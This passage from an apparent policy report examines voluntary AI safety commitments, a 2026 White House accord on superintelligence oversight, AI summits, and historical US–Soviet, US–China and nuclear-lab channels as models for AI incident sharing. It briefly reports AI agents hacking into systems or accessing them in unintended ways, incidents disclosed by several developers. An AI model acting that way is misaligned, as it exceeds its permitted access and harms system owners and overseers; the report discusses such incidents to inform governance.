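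The frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria require much more than the Seoul text does, so a company could score 18 percent without having broken most of its promises. However, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which suggests that the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores.

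The results on the central promises are more worrying. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the frameworks. SaferAI gave every company less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, since many thresholds depended on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. The companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, but most used phrases such as "may consider" in their frameworks for major steps like pausing development.

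Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If each one relaxes its safeguards because another already has, they could all end up with weaker standards without any of them openly abandoning its promise. The signatories had promised to explain changes to their approach publicly, but the SaferAI assessors found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. The assessors examined documents, though, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

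Developers that fail to keep a promise at first may still keep it later. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give UK AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of that year, UK AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

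### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should also check it, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this work. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents.

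As in Seoul, a government convened the companies and they made the promises. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither names a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves. The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

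The promises became more precise on December 3, when administration officials met the companies' representatives. CNA reports that the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also made the slightly weaker promise to "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

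One government and six companies set these dates about nine weeks after signing, while the Seoul signatories gave themselves nearly nine months to publish a framework. The dates will also be easy to check, but knowing that a company has hired an auditor by December 31 reveals little about what the auditor can see. METR has considerably broader rights at Anthropic than Apollo Research has at OpenAI, and the accord does not specify which would be enough.

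The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 are a useful precedent. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their models.

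The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. This doesn't show that membership made them keep their promises, because they are also among the richest developers, and the indicators gave credit for having a forum to share information.

Wang and colleagues blame the 2023 commitments for including no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. The accord partly corrects this by adding an outside auditor, but the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. The public could therefore learn that all six companies had met every deadline without learning whether any had failed an audit.

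The accord also covers fewer companies than the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and neither did any foreign developer.

### What a summit can add

In Seoul, governments mainly helped by bringing in a wider range of developers. Two governments persuaded the Frontier Model Forum's members, xAI, and developers from China, France, Canada, South Korea and the Emirates to sign the same text. A Chinese company that could hardly join the Forum could still sign, because signing did not require sharing secrets with its rivals.

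A summit also sets a public deadline and gives ministers a reason to announce something new. The British and American AI safety institutes both date from the Bletchley summit, and they have since done far more technical work than the delegates could have in two days. Summits can also lend legitimacy to companies' promises, though this is harder to measure. Developers that agree among themselves to hold back dangerous models may look like a cartel, as the reaction to the proposed antitrust waiver showed. A promise made at governments' request, with each company setting its own thresholds, is less likely to raise that suspicion, though it gives no legal immunity.

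A summit agreement cannot include much technical detail because every government has to accept the text. A threshold precise enough to be useful would affect some countries' companies more than others, and might require evidence that a developer or an intelligence agency wants to keep secret. Ministers can avoid these arguments by endorsing principles instead. Some governments also oppose the aim itself. In New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralized oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology, Nolan reports.

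Each host can also change the summit's theme, and nobody has to follow up on earlier promises that no longer fit it. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from Carnegie India, Singh et al. trace a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

The next summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust," will take place in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. Its priorities are prosperity and the responsible use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the organizers have left room on the agenda for new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading preparations. The Swiss government wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The United Arab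 Emirates will host in 2028.

Stable processes would help, because the meetings are getting further apart. The first two summits were about six months apart, and the New Delhi and Geneva summits will be 16 months apart. By comparison, UK AISI's published results on a single model went out of date in about a month.

The best defense of the summits is that voluntary promises can lead to law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were "a good sign," and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Individual jurisdictions have already moved in this direction. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a safety framework, and California requires large developers to publish one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to the SaferAI assessment, although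 it is unclear what would count as a violation. Legislators could more easily require such documents once leading companies had shown they could write them.

This defense is persuasive for Seoul, but much less so for Paris and New Delhi, where companies added little on severe risks that a legislator could use. The California law may also give companies a reason to keep their own rules vague, since they face fines for breaking them. A summit could counter this by asking for specific thresholds and publishing a list of which companies have provided them. METR already keeps a list of frameworks, so the Swiss hosts could do this without a new treaty.

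If governments controlled AI developers, summits would be more powerful in one respect, because ministers could bind developers directly by signing a commitment. But the Seoul commitments rely on home governments to receive the information that companies can't publish. A government that controlled a developer would be reporting to itself, and other countries would have to rely on its public statements alone.

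## Keeping a channel open through a political crisis

An incident channel has to work even when relations between the two governments are at their worst. A government can refuse one summit declaration and sign the next with little lost, but a warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems can't wait that long. AI talks are too new to show whether official channels can work under such conditions, whereas military and nuclear talks have a much longer record.

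| Shock | What stopped | What continued or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Some social events around the US–Soviet naval review | The review itself, in May 1980 |
| Soviet downing of a Korean airliner, September 1983 | No part of the naval agreement | Protests under the agreement, and the 1984 review |
| Soviet killing of a US officer, March 1985 | The naval review due in May | The review, six months late |
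| Russian annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Regular contact between the US and Russian navies | The annual naval review |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three US–China military channels and cooperation on five other subjects | Defense policy talks after 17 months, maritime safety talks after 20 |
| US downing of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | A call between the defense chiefs | An agreement to restore military contacts, nine months later |
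| Russian suspension of the New START nuclear treaty, February 2023 | Inspections, data exchange and the treaty's own notices | Missile-launch notices under a 1988 agreement |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | US–China arms-control consultations | No date for another round when China announced the halt |

### The talks that China broke off

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In response, China canceled talks between regional military commanders, the annual defense policy talks, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

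The defense policy talks resumed in January 2024, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the maritime group met again that April, for the first time since December 2021. Its members had gone more than two years without meeting, although the cancellation lasted only 20 months.

China also refused a direct call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, who asked to speak to his counterpart immediately after US jets shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 (CNN, 2023). A Chinese military spokesman said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue" (The Washington Times, 2023). This is a discouraging precedent for AI incidents, because any serious incident would also create a poor atmosphere for dialogue.

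In July 2024 China put off the next round of arms-control consultations with the United States. The only recent round, in November 2023, had been the first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, reports that Beijing said it would keep communicating only if Washington respected its "core interests." But US arms sales to Taiwan may not be the whole explanation. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. Poor results make talks easier for a government to cancel.

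The United States, too, suspended military contacts with China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and resumed them in 1993, according to Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014).

Expert channels helped repair some of the damage. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that her side used unofficial meetings to float ideas about which military talks to restart, at what level and on what topics. Officials then negotiated the details, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in November 2023. The retired general Jack Shanahan credits years of similar meetings for the leaders' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He took part in such meetings, so he may overrate them. But the statement came four months after China halted the official arms-control talks, so something other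 than those talks must have prepared it.

### The navies that kept meeting

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped into each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's ships. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to stop this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement bans simulated attacks on each other's ships, requires recognized signals when ships maneuver close together, and normally calls for three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. The navies report incidents to each other through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review them.

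Naval officers on both sides run the agreement, and some of them might have to apply it at sea. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to this.

The agreement came under strain in 1980, soon after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. In April the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations, most of them against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing the May review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked officials out of it. He argued that the Soviets might claim a breach and demand to renegotiate, and that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the lavish excursions. This offended their hosts, who kept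 pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes an American admiral who found the Soviets very conciliatory at the next review. A colleague thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement partly because it gave them a direct relationship with the US Navy. If so, the people who ran the channel had a selfish reason to defend it against their own government.

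American civilians did more harm to it in 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered that the review be strictly business to protest the killing of Major Arthur Nicholson by a Soviet sentry in East Germany, and the Soviets pulled out. According to the 1985 Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, he acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state. The delegations finally met in November.

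The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Copp (2016) reported that the two navies stopped communicating regularly after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but still held the review in Naples in June 2016. They skipped 2020 because of COVID-19 and met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). They are not known to have held a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it is unclear whether the practice survived that much larger crisis.

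### Notices that continued without a treaty

A radar operator who sees a missile rise from a submarine can't tell in the first few seconds whether it is a test. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. The messages go through centers that the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up for such exchanges.

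Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in February 2023. On March 29, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that all notifications under the treaty had stopped, along with data exchange and inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. This seemed to include notices of missile tests. He corrected himself the next day, and *Russia to Keep Missile Test Notices Under Cold War-era Deal* (Associated Press, 2023) reported that Russia would still give notice under a 1988 agreement. Ryabkov would not say whether that agreement covered every test that New START had covered, according to Isachenkov. In June, when Washington reduced the treaty data it shared, both governments again said they would keep sending launch notices, according to China Daily.

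Broader channels between the same two countries did worse. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. A high-level line between American and Russian commanders was out of use from autumn 2021 until February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). Commanders could have used that line to discuss almost anything, including the war, whereas a launch notice contains a few facts that neither side needs to discuss.

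### What protected them

The naval agreement and the launch notices each cover a narrow subject. Known people run them often enough for the work to become routine. Both sides also benefit, since neither wants a collision or a false alarm to start a war.

These features do not guarantee survival. The maritime talks that China canceled in 2022 had most of them. The two defense departments set up those talks in 1998, borrowing many provisions from the US–Soviet agreement, including yearly consultations between officers. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests several reasons why they held up less well:

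- The governments disagree about the waters involved. The United States wants its crews to operate safely in what it considers international waters, while China also wants foreign forces to leave them.
- Both sides now publicize bad behavior. The Americans and Soviets kept their complaints confidential, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. A Chinese admiral could hardly say that about a video that millions of people had watched.
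- The agreement is between two ministries, so it may carry less weight with the Chinese leadership than one signed on behalf of both heads of government.

The disagreement about the waters is probably the most important. If China wants American ships to stay away, some fear of an accident helps it, and the safety talks look like a favor to the Americans. The other items on the 2022 list fit this explanation, because Washington particularly wanted cooperation on drugs and climate change, which made that cooperation useful for Beijing to withhold. A channel therefore seems safest when each side would miss it about equally, and confidentiality would probably help too.

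An AI incident channel could benefit the two countries more equally than the maritime one does. American warships patrol near China far more often than Chinese ships patrol near California, but AI agents from either country can break into computers in the other, so China would lose a source of warnings if it stopped answering.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which argues against copying the Soviet arrangement, also notes that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the Chinese coast guard ships and fishing boats that did most of the harassing. An AI agreement that covered only government systems would have a much bigger gap, since private companies run nearly all the agents that have caused trouble so far.

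### Lawsuits, the Pentagon and export rules

American developers have had serious disputes too. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two companies published their tests of each other's models later that month. The dispute doesn't seem to have damaged this cooperation, though they had finished most of the work before the dispute began.

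The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a harder test. In late February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic sued the government in March. But by April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about model copying through the Frontier Model Forum, and in May the Forum said this sharing had led to safety improvements at its member companies. Anthropic's contact with government testers also either recovered or never stopped, since in September the White House wanted them to examine the company's new model first.

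Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI provide less evidence about resilience, because his company xAI is not in the Forum and had no known safety exchange with OpenAI to interrupt. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and xAI sued it over trade secrets in 2025. OpenAI and xAI both signed the White House Accord in September 2026. A lawsuit between two Forum members would be more informative, because lawyers might tell engineers to stop writing to the other side in case a court demanded the messages.

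Export rules seem to discourage sharing without stopping it. The Forum's director asked Congress in June 2026 to clarify what security information members may exchange, which suggests company lawyers were unsure. The directive that month against foreign users of Anthropic's models stopped some access, but there is no public sign that it interrupted sharing among American companies.

No industry safety channel is known to have shut down because of these disputes, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. China announces a suspension so that Washington will notice, whereas a company that stopped sending jailbreaks to a rival would have no reason to tell anyone. The Forum does not publish how many exchanges take place, so outsiders would not see a drop in March 2026.

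Comparing the Forum with US–China diplomacy is also unfair to the diplomats, because the Forum's members share a home government and have never had to cooperate through anything like a Taiwan crisis. American and Chinese companies have cut each other off too, through bans on Chinese customers and accusations of copying. It is fairer to compare the Forum with official channels between friendly countries, such as British access to American models, which took about five weeks to restore in autumn 2026.

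### Talks and chip controls in late 2026

By late 2026 the United States and China were talking while restricting each other's technology. Export controls barely came up at the September summit where the leaders agreed on an AI dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this "especially strange," because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Chan thinks Beijing has become more confident that China can make its own chips. Market forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026 support his view.

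The new American chip restrictions of November 16 were a sharper provocation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Military officers from both countries held their maritime safety talks in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. Defense officials had met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communications.

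The US-China maritime group met in Hawaii in November 2025, in the same week that the Trump administration signed a $330 million arms deal with Taiwan, according to TAG24's *US and China hold "frank and constructive" talks on maritime security*. China condemned the sale, but the meeting went ahead. In July 2024, China had halted arms-control talks over similar sales.

The maritime channel's design had changed little in the meantime, so better design can't explain why it survived this time. It more likely survived because both leaders wanted calm. Trump and Xi had met the month before the Hawaii talks, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. The channels may last only as long as both leaders want calm. The trade truce is due for renewal by January 10, 2027, and the new Congress may press for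 stricter chip controls.

The AI dialogue is particularly vulnerable to a political crisis because the officials who run it also negotiate tariffs. If the trade talks collapse, Bessent and He will have fewer reasons to meet. The Soviet and American admirals could keep meeting partly because they had nothing else to negotiate.

### A meeting is not yet a working channel

Meetings can continue on schedule and still be useless. The US–China maritime agreement was three years old when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. Griffiths (2010) concludes in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that the agreement seems to have contributed nothing to preventing or resolving the incident. The US–Russian reviews may have lost some of their value too. In 2016 the US Navy used the Naples meeting to complain about dangerous flying, but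 it still reported close encounters that summer.

The early reviews have a better record because both sides changed their behavior. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped." The Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman was praising his own navy's agreement, and détente probably explains part of the early fall in incidents. But the improvement continued into the 1980s, when relations were much worse.

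The current US–China military talks provide little comparable evidence. In Shanghai, the two sides reviewed the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* describes slow progress and disagreement within the US administration. The military hotline restored after November 2023 has reportedly seen limited use, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. This may be because there was little to discuss.

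War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. The number of sessions held through the AI channel will therefore matter less than whether duty officers answer a test message on an ordinary day, and whether a developer ever changes something because of a notice. Small, regular messages would make this easier to check. They would also give the operators on both sides a working exchange they want to keep, which may be the best protection against their own governments closing the channel.

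State control of AI developers would put more of the cooperation at risk. When Beijing suspended cooperation with Washington in 2022, it included subjects such as drug enforcement that had nothing to do with Taiwan, because it controlled them and could withhold them. Contacts between safety researchers could be suspended in the same way if both governments ran their countries' laboratories. Today, an American official who wants to punish a rival government can cancel a meeting, but can't as easily stop an engineer at one American company from warning an engineer at another.

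## Official and laboratory channels in nuclear security work

In 1994, American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, which belonged to their governments, began signing contracts with each other to protect bomb material from theft. The two governments already had an official program for the same purpose, so comparing the two efforts is a useful test of whether technical staff can work across a border when governments control the laboratories on both sides. American and Chinese weapons scientists tried something similar in the same decade, until allegations of espionage ended it.

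### The material and its guards

The Soviet Union produced about 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 200 tons of plutonium. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), an audit for the US Congress, 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium could be enough for a bomb. Much of this material was outside weapons, at an estimated 80 to 100 sites.

Soviet nuclear security had relied on closed cities, close surveillance of employees and severe punishment, all of which weakened when the state collapsed. Many sites kept their records on paper and sealed containers with wire and wax, which an employee could replace unnoticed. In March 1995 the auditors visited a building at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow that held several hundred kilograms of bomb-usable material. An institute official accompanied them, but nobody asked for identification, and the only guard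 inside was unarmed.

Insiders could also steal a little at a time. In 1992 an employee of the Luch research institute took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 20 to 25 thefts. A portal monitor, which senses radiation from material carried through a gate, might have detected the thefts. Accurate accounts might have revealed them too, but many sites identified the type of material without measuring the amount. Both American programs set out to supply monitors, fences, sensors and computerized accounts.

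### Two programs for one job

| | Government-to-government | Laboratory-to-laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agreements from 1993, under a fund that Congress created in 1991 | April 1994 |
| Countries | Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and, from 1995, Belarus | Russia |
| Budget to the end of fiscal year 1995 | $63.5 million, including $30 million for Russia | $17.1 million |
| Spent by then | $3.8 million, including $2 million in Russia | $14.3 million |
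| First Russian sites | A plant making low-enriched reactor fuel | Research reactors and weapons laboratories |
| Purchasing | American goods and services wherever feasible | American, Russian or other suppliers |
| Checks on the money | A right to audit at 30 days' notice | Payment only for specified products, after inspection |
| Results by January 1996 | No project complete; new equipment at one Russian plant | Better controls at five Russian sites |

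The laboratory program had spent 84 percent of its budget by the end of fiscal year 1995, while the official program had spent 7 percent of its Russian budget. GAO warns that spending figures can understate the work done. It had earlier found that work under the wider official fund was worth almost twice the reported spending. Even if the Russian figure were doubled to 14 percent, it would still be far below the laboratory program's.

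The US Department of Energy carried out both the official and laboratory programs, so better staff probably don't explain the difference between them. Access was a bigger obstacle for the official program. In March 1994, American officials proposed starting at two plants that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused, arguing that the two sides first needed experience with low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The ministry also rejected a plan for quick repairs that summer, and did not let the official program into sites with bomb-usable material until January 1995.

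Pentagon officials told the auditors that the rules on audits and American goods had caused further delay. The ministry and Russia's new nuclear regulator were also disputing who was in charge. A presidential decree in September 1994 gave the regulator the leading role in overseeing the security of nuclear materials, but the dispute continued.

The laboratories could start without settling any of this. At a Kurchatov reactor site with about 80 kilograms of bomb-usable material, they installed a fence, cameras, a portal monitor and computerized accounts. At Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, they began using bar codes and radiation measurements to protect 70,000 to 80,000 fuel disks small enough for a thief to pocket easily. In March 1995 they demonstrated a complete system at Arzamas-16, a weapons laboratory, with equipment from both countries. The demonstration made other Russian weapons sites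 more interested in joining, though it protected no material directly. By August, representatives of Russia's four warhead assembly plants were meeting to discuss joint work.

The count of five improved sites is a little generous, because at one of them, Tomsk-7, the program had only started delivering monitors. Pentagon officials also objected to the audit's comparison of the two programs, which they considered complementary, and GAO changed its text. Their objection had some merit, because the official program was also helping three other countries, whose governments were more willing than Russia's to admit Americans. It was helping them write national regulations and build reporting systems, which two laboratories can't do by contract.

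The laboratories also had a head start that the official dates don't show. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, dates their cooperation to his first visits to Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. But if his dates are right, the scientists had known each other for about two years before the security program began, and some of the time they seemed to save in 1994 had gone into that earlier contact.

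### Money from one side, trust from the other

The laboratory program always depended on government. The Pentagon's fund was supposed to provide $15 million of the program's $17.1 million budget, but the transfer came late, and the Department of Energy advanced $8.2 million of its own money so that work could continue. Without this advance, the laboratory program, though faster than the official one, would also have had to wait for payment.

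Governments also supplied the authority to open sites. In June 1995, a joint commission named after Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin opened five more high-priority Russian sites to the official program. The laboratories' work may have made the ministry less nervous about admitting Americans. But police had also seized smuggled bomb material in Germany and Prague during 1994, including 2.72 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that December, a few weeks before the ministry changed its mind. The audit does not establish which mattered more.

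The laboratory staff made the work faster and probably built trust. The evidence for the speed is good because an outside auditor recorded what they installed and when. The evidence that they passed on tacit knowledge is thinner, since an audit covers equipment such as fences and monitors but not what Russian engineers learned while installing it. Hecker gives a better example of this from his later work in China. Chinese specialists at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem there. Several visits and workshops, which included accounts of the September 11 attacks and of material the Soviets had left at a test site in Kazakhstan, persuaded them that they needed to do more. Sending them a report on terrorism would have been much quicker, but they might not have believed it.

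### Why the programs merged

In September 1995 President Clinton told the Department of Energy to plan for better controls by 2002 at every site in the former Soviet Union with bomb-usable material. From fiscal year 1996 the department funded and managed the official program, which it had previously run with Pentagon money. It could now set priorities for both the official and laboratory programs, and it no longer had to wait for a transfer of funds before paying a Russian laboratory. It also began building a system to track the two programs' costs together, which nobody in the department had been doing.

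Both routes survived the merger. Of the $70 million planned for fiscal year 1996, $40 million was for work between laboratories, $15 million for work between governments, $10 million for cooperation with the Russian regulator and $5 million for naval fuel. More than half the money was meant for the laboratory program, which had been the smaller and newer of the two and was now backed by a presidential order.

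The department expected to need $400 million over seven years. The 1996 audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, warned that the total could exceed $1 billion, because nobody knew how many sites there were or what each would cost. A later GAO audit of the same title found that the department had spent $449.2 million in the first four years, which is not necessarily evidence of waste given the earlier warning.

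Checking how Russia used the help was harder than paying for it. The official agreements gave Americans the right to visit any site that received assistance, while the laboratories relied on inspecting what they had paid for, supplemented by photographs, videotapes and limited visits. GAO warned that Russia might refuse direct checks at some highly sensitive sites. The United States accepted weaker proof in order to improve security at those sites, rather than insist on full audits and risk being kept out. That seems sensible, since the material might otherwise have been protected by only a single unarmed guard.

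### American and Chinese weapons scientists

The Chinese contacts grew out of physics. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982, the first Westerner to do so, and brought home rock samples for his old colleagues to analyze. Scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, came to Los Alamos in 1988. Five Americans made a return visit to Lop Nur and the academy's sites in 1990. According to Hecker, three of the five worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The visits were plainly also a way to study the other side's weapons, and both governments must have understood this.

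Yang Fujia, the Chinese physicist who arranged many of the visits, advised Hecker in 1994 that he could come as a scientist and deal with the academy, or come as an official and deal with the military commission above it, but with "no mixing." The academy's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, but he needed permission from higher up once foreign officials took part. A state laboratory could therefore have considerable freedom to talk to foreigners, as long as its government allowed it.

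Hecker wanted to know how well China protected its nuclear material. At a civilian institute in Beijing in March 1994, he found lax or nonexistent safety and security practices. The State Department approved exchanges between the laboratories that July, and in October he took four colleagues to the academy's main site at Mianyang. He describes their hosts as candid, and they said openly that China wanted a few more nuclear tests before a test ban. China carried out one of those tests that same week, but Hecker did not know about it at the time. Scientists who discuss their research frankly may still withhold important information from visitors.

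Washington supervised the exchanges with China much more tightly than those with Russia. Officials from six agencies and White House offices oversaw them, largely because they feared espionage and suspected China of links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the work to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and both countries brought in their civilian laboratories. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how a complete system for protecting nuclear material would work.

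That demonstration came almost four years after the State Department gave its approval. The Russian program had finished the first phase of work at Obninsk in about 17 months. China's sites did not face the same emergency, so the supervision explains only part of the difference. Hecker also blames the supervision for breaking the American laboratories' ties with the Chinese weapons scientists they had come to know. He later learned from Hu Side, a former head of the academy, that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Washington had restricted the subject so narrowly that it excluded nearly everyone it might have wanted to meet.

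### How espionage allegations ended the exchanges

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China possessed detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. In 1998 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, which was investigating satellite launches on Chinese rockets, widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. The newspaper later said its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Prosecutors charged a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, with mishandling restricted data but not with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count.

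China probably did obtain classified American warhead information by espionage. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that it had, and that this had probably sped up its weapons program. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. No public evidence shows that the exchange program was the source. The informant came forward in 1995, two years before the first joint projects, though Chinese scientists had been visiting the laboratories since the 1970s. The panel recommended a separate assessment of laboratory contacts and noted their potential value for safety. Hecker complains that Washington ignored this advice.

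China ended all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for the next few years, and American agencies and Congress also strongly discouraged it. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. An attempt to revive contact failed because the Bush administration could agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial." A public accusation can do more lasting damage to the people running a channel than a canceled meeting can. Hu told Hecker that the accusations of theft had humiliated China's weapons scientists, some of whose own relatives believed the charges.

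Civilian cooperation recovered, with American and Chinese agencies securing radioactive sources at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics and opening a nuclear security training center outside the city in 2016. Hecker believes that China's weapons sites benefited indirectly through Chinese civilian institutes, but admits that the Americans can't be sure how much the weapons sites adopted. The official work has since stalled again. NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear threats, attributes this to strategic competition, although Chinese and American experts still met at the center that July.

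China's weapons academy also began working with Russia's weapons laboratories in the early 1990s, and that cooperation was continuing in 2020, according to a letter from that year. As far as outsiders can tell, the Russian and Chinese scientists mostly discussed research relevant to weapons, not the security of nuclear material. When the American exchanges ended, the academy therefore still had access to foreign weapons expertise, but the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese program.

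### What a document can carry

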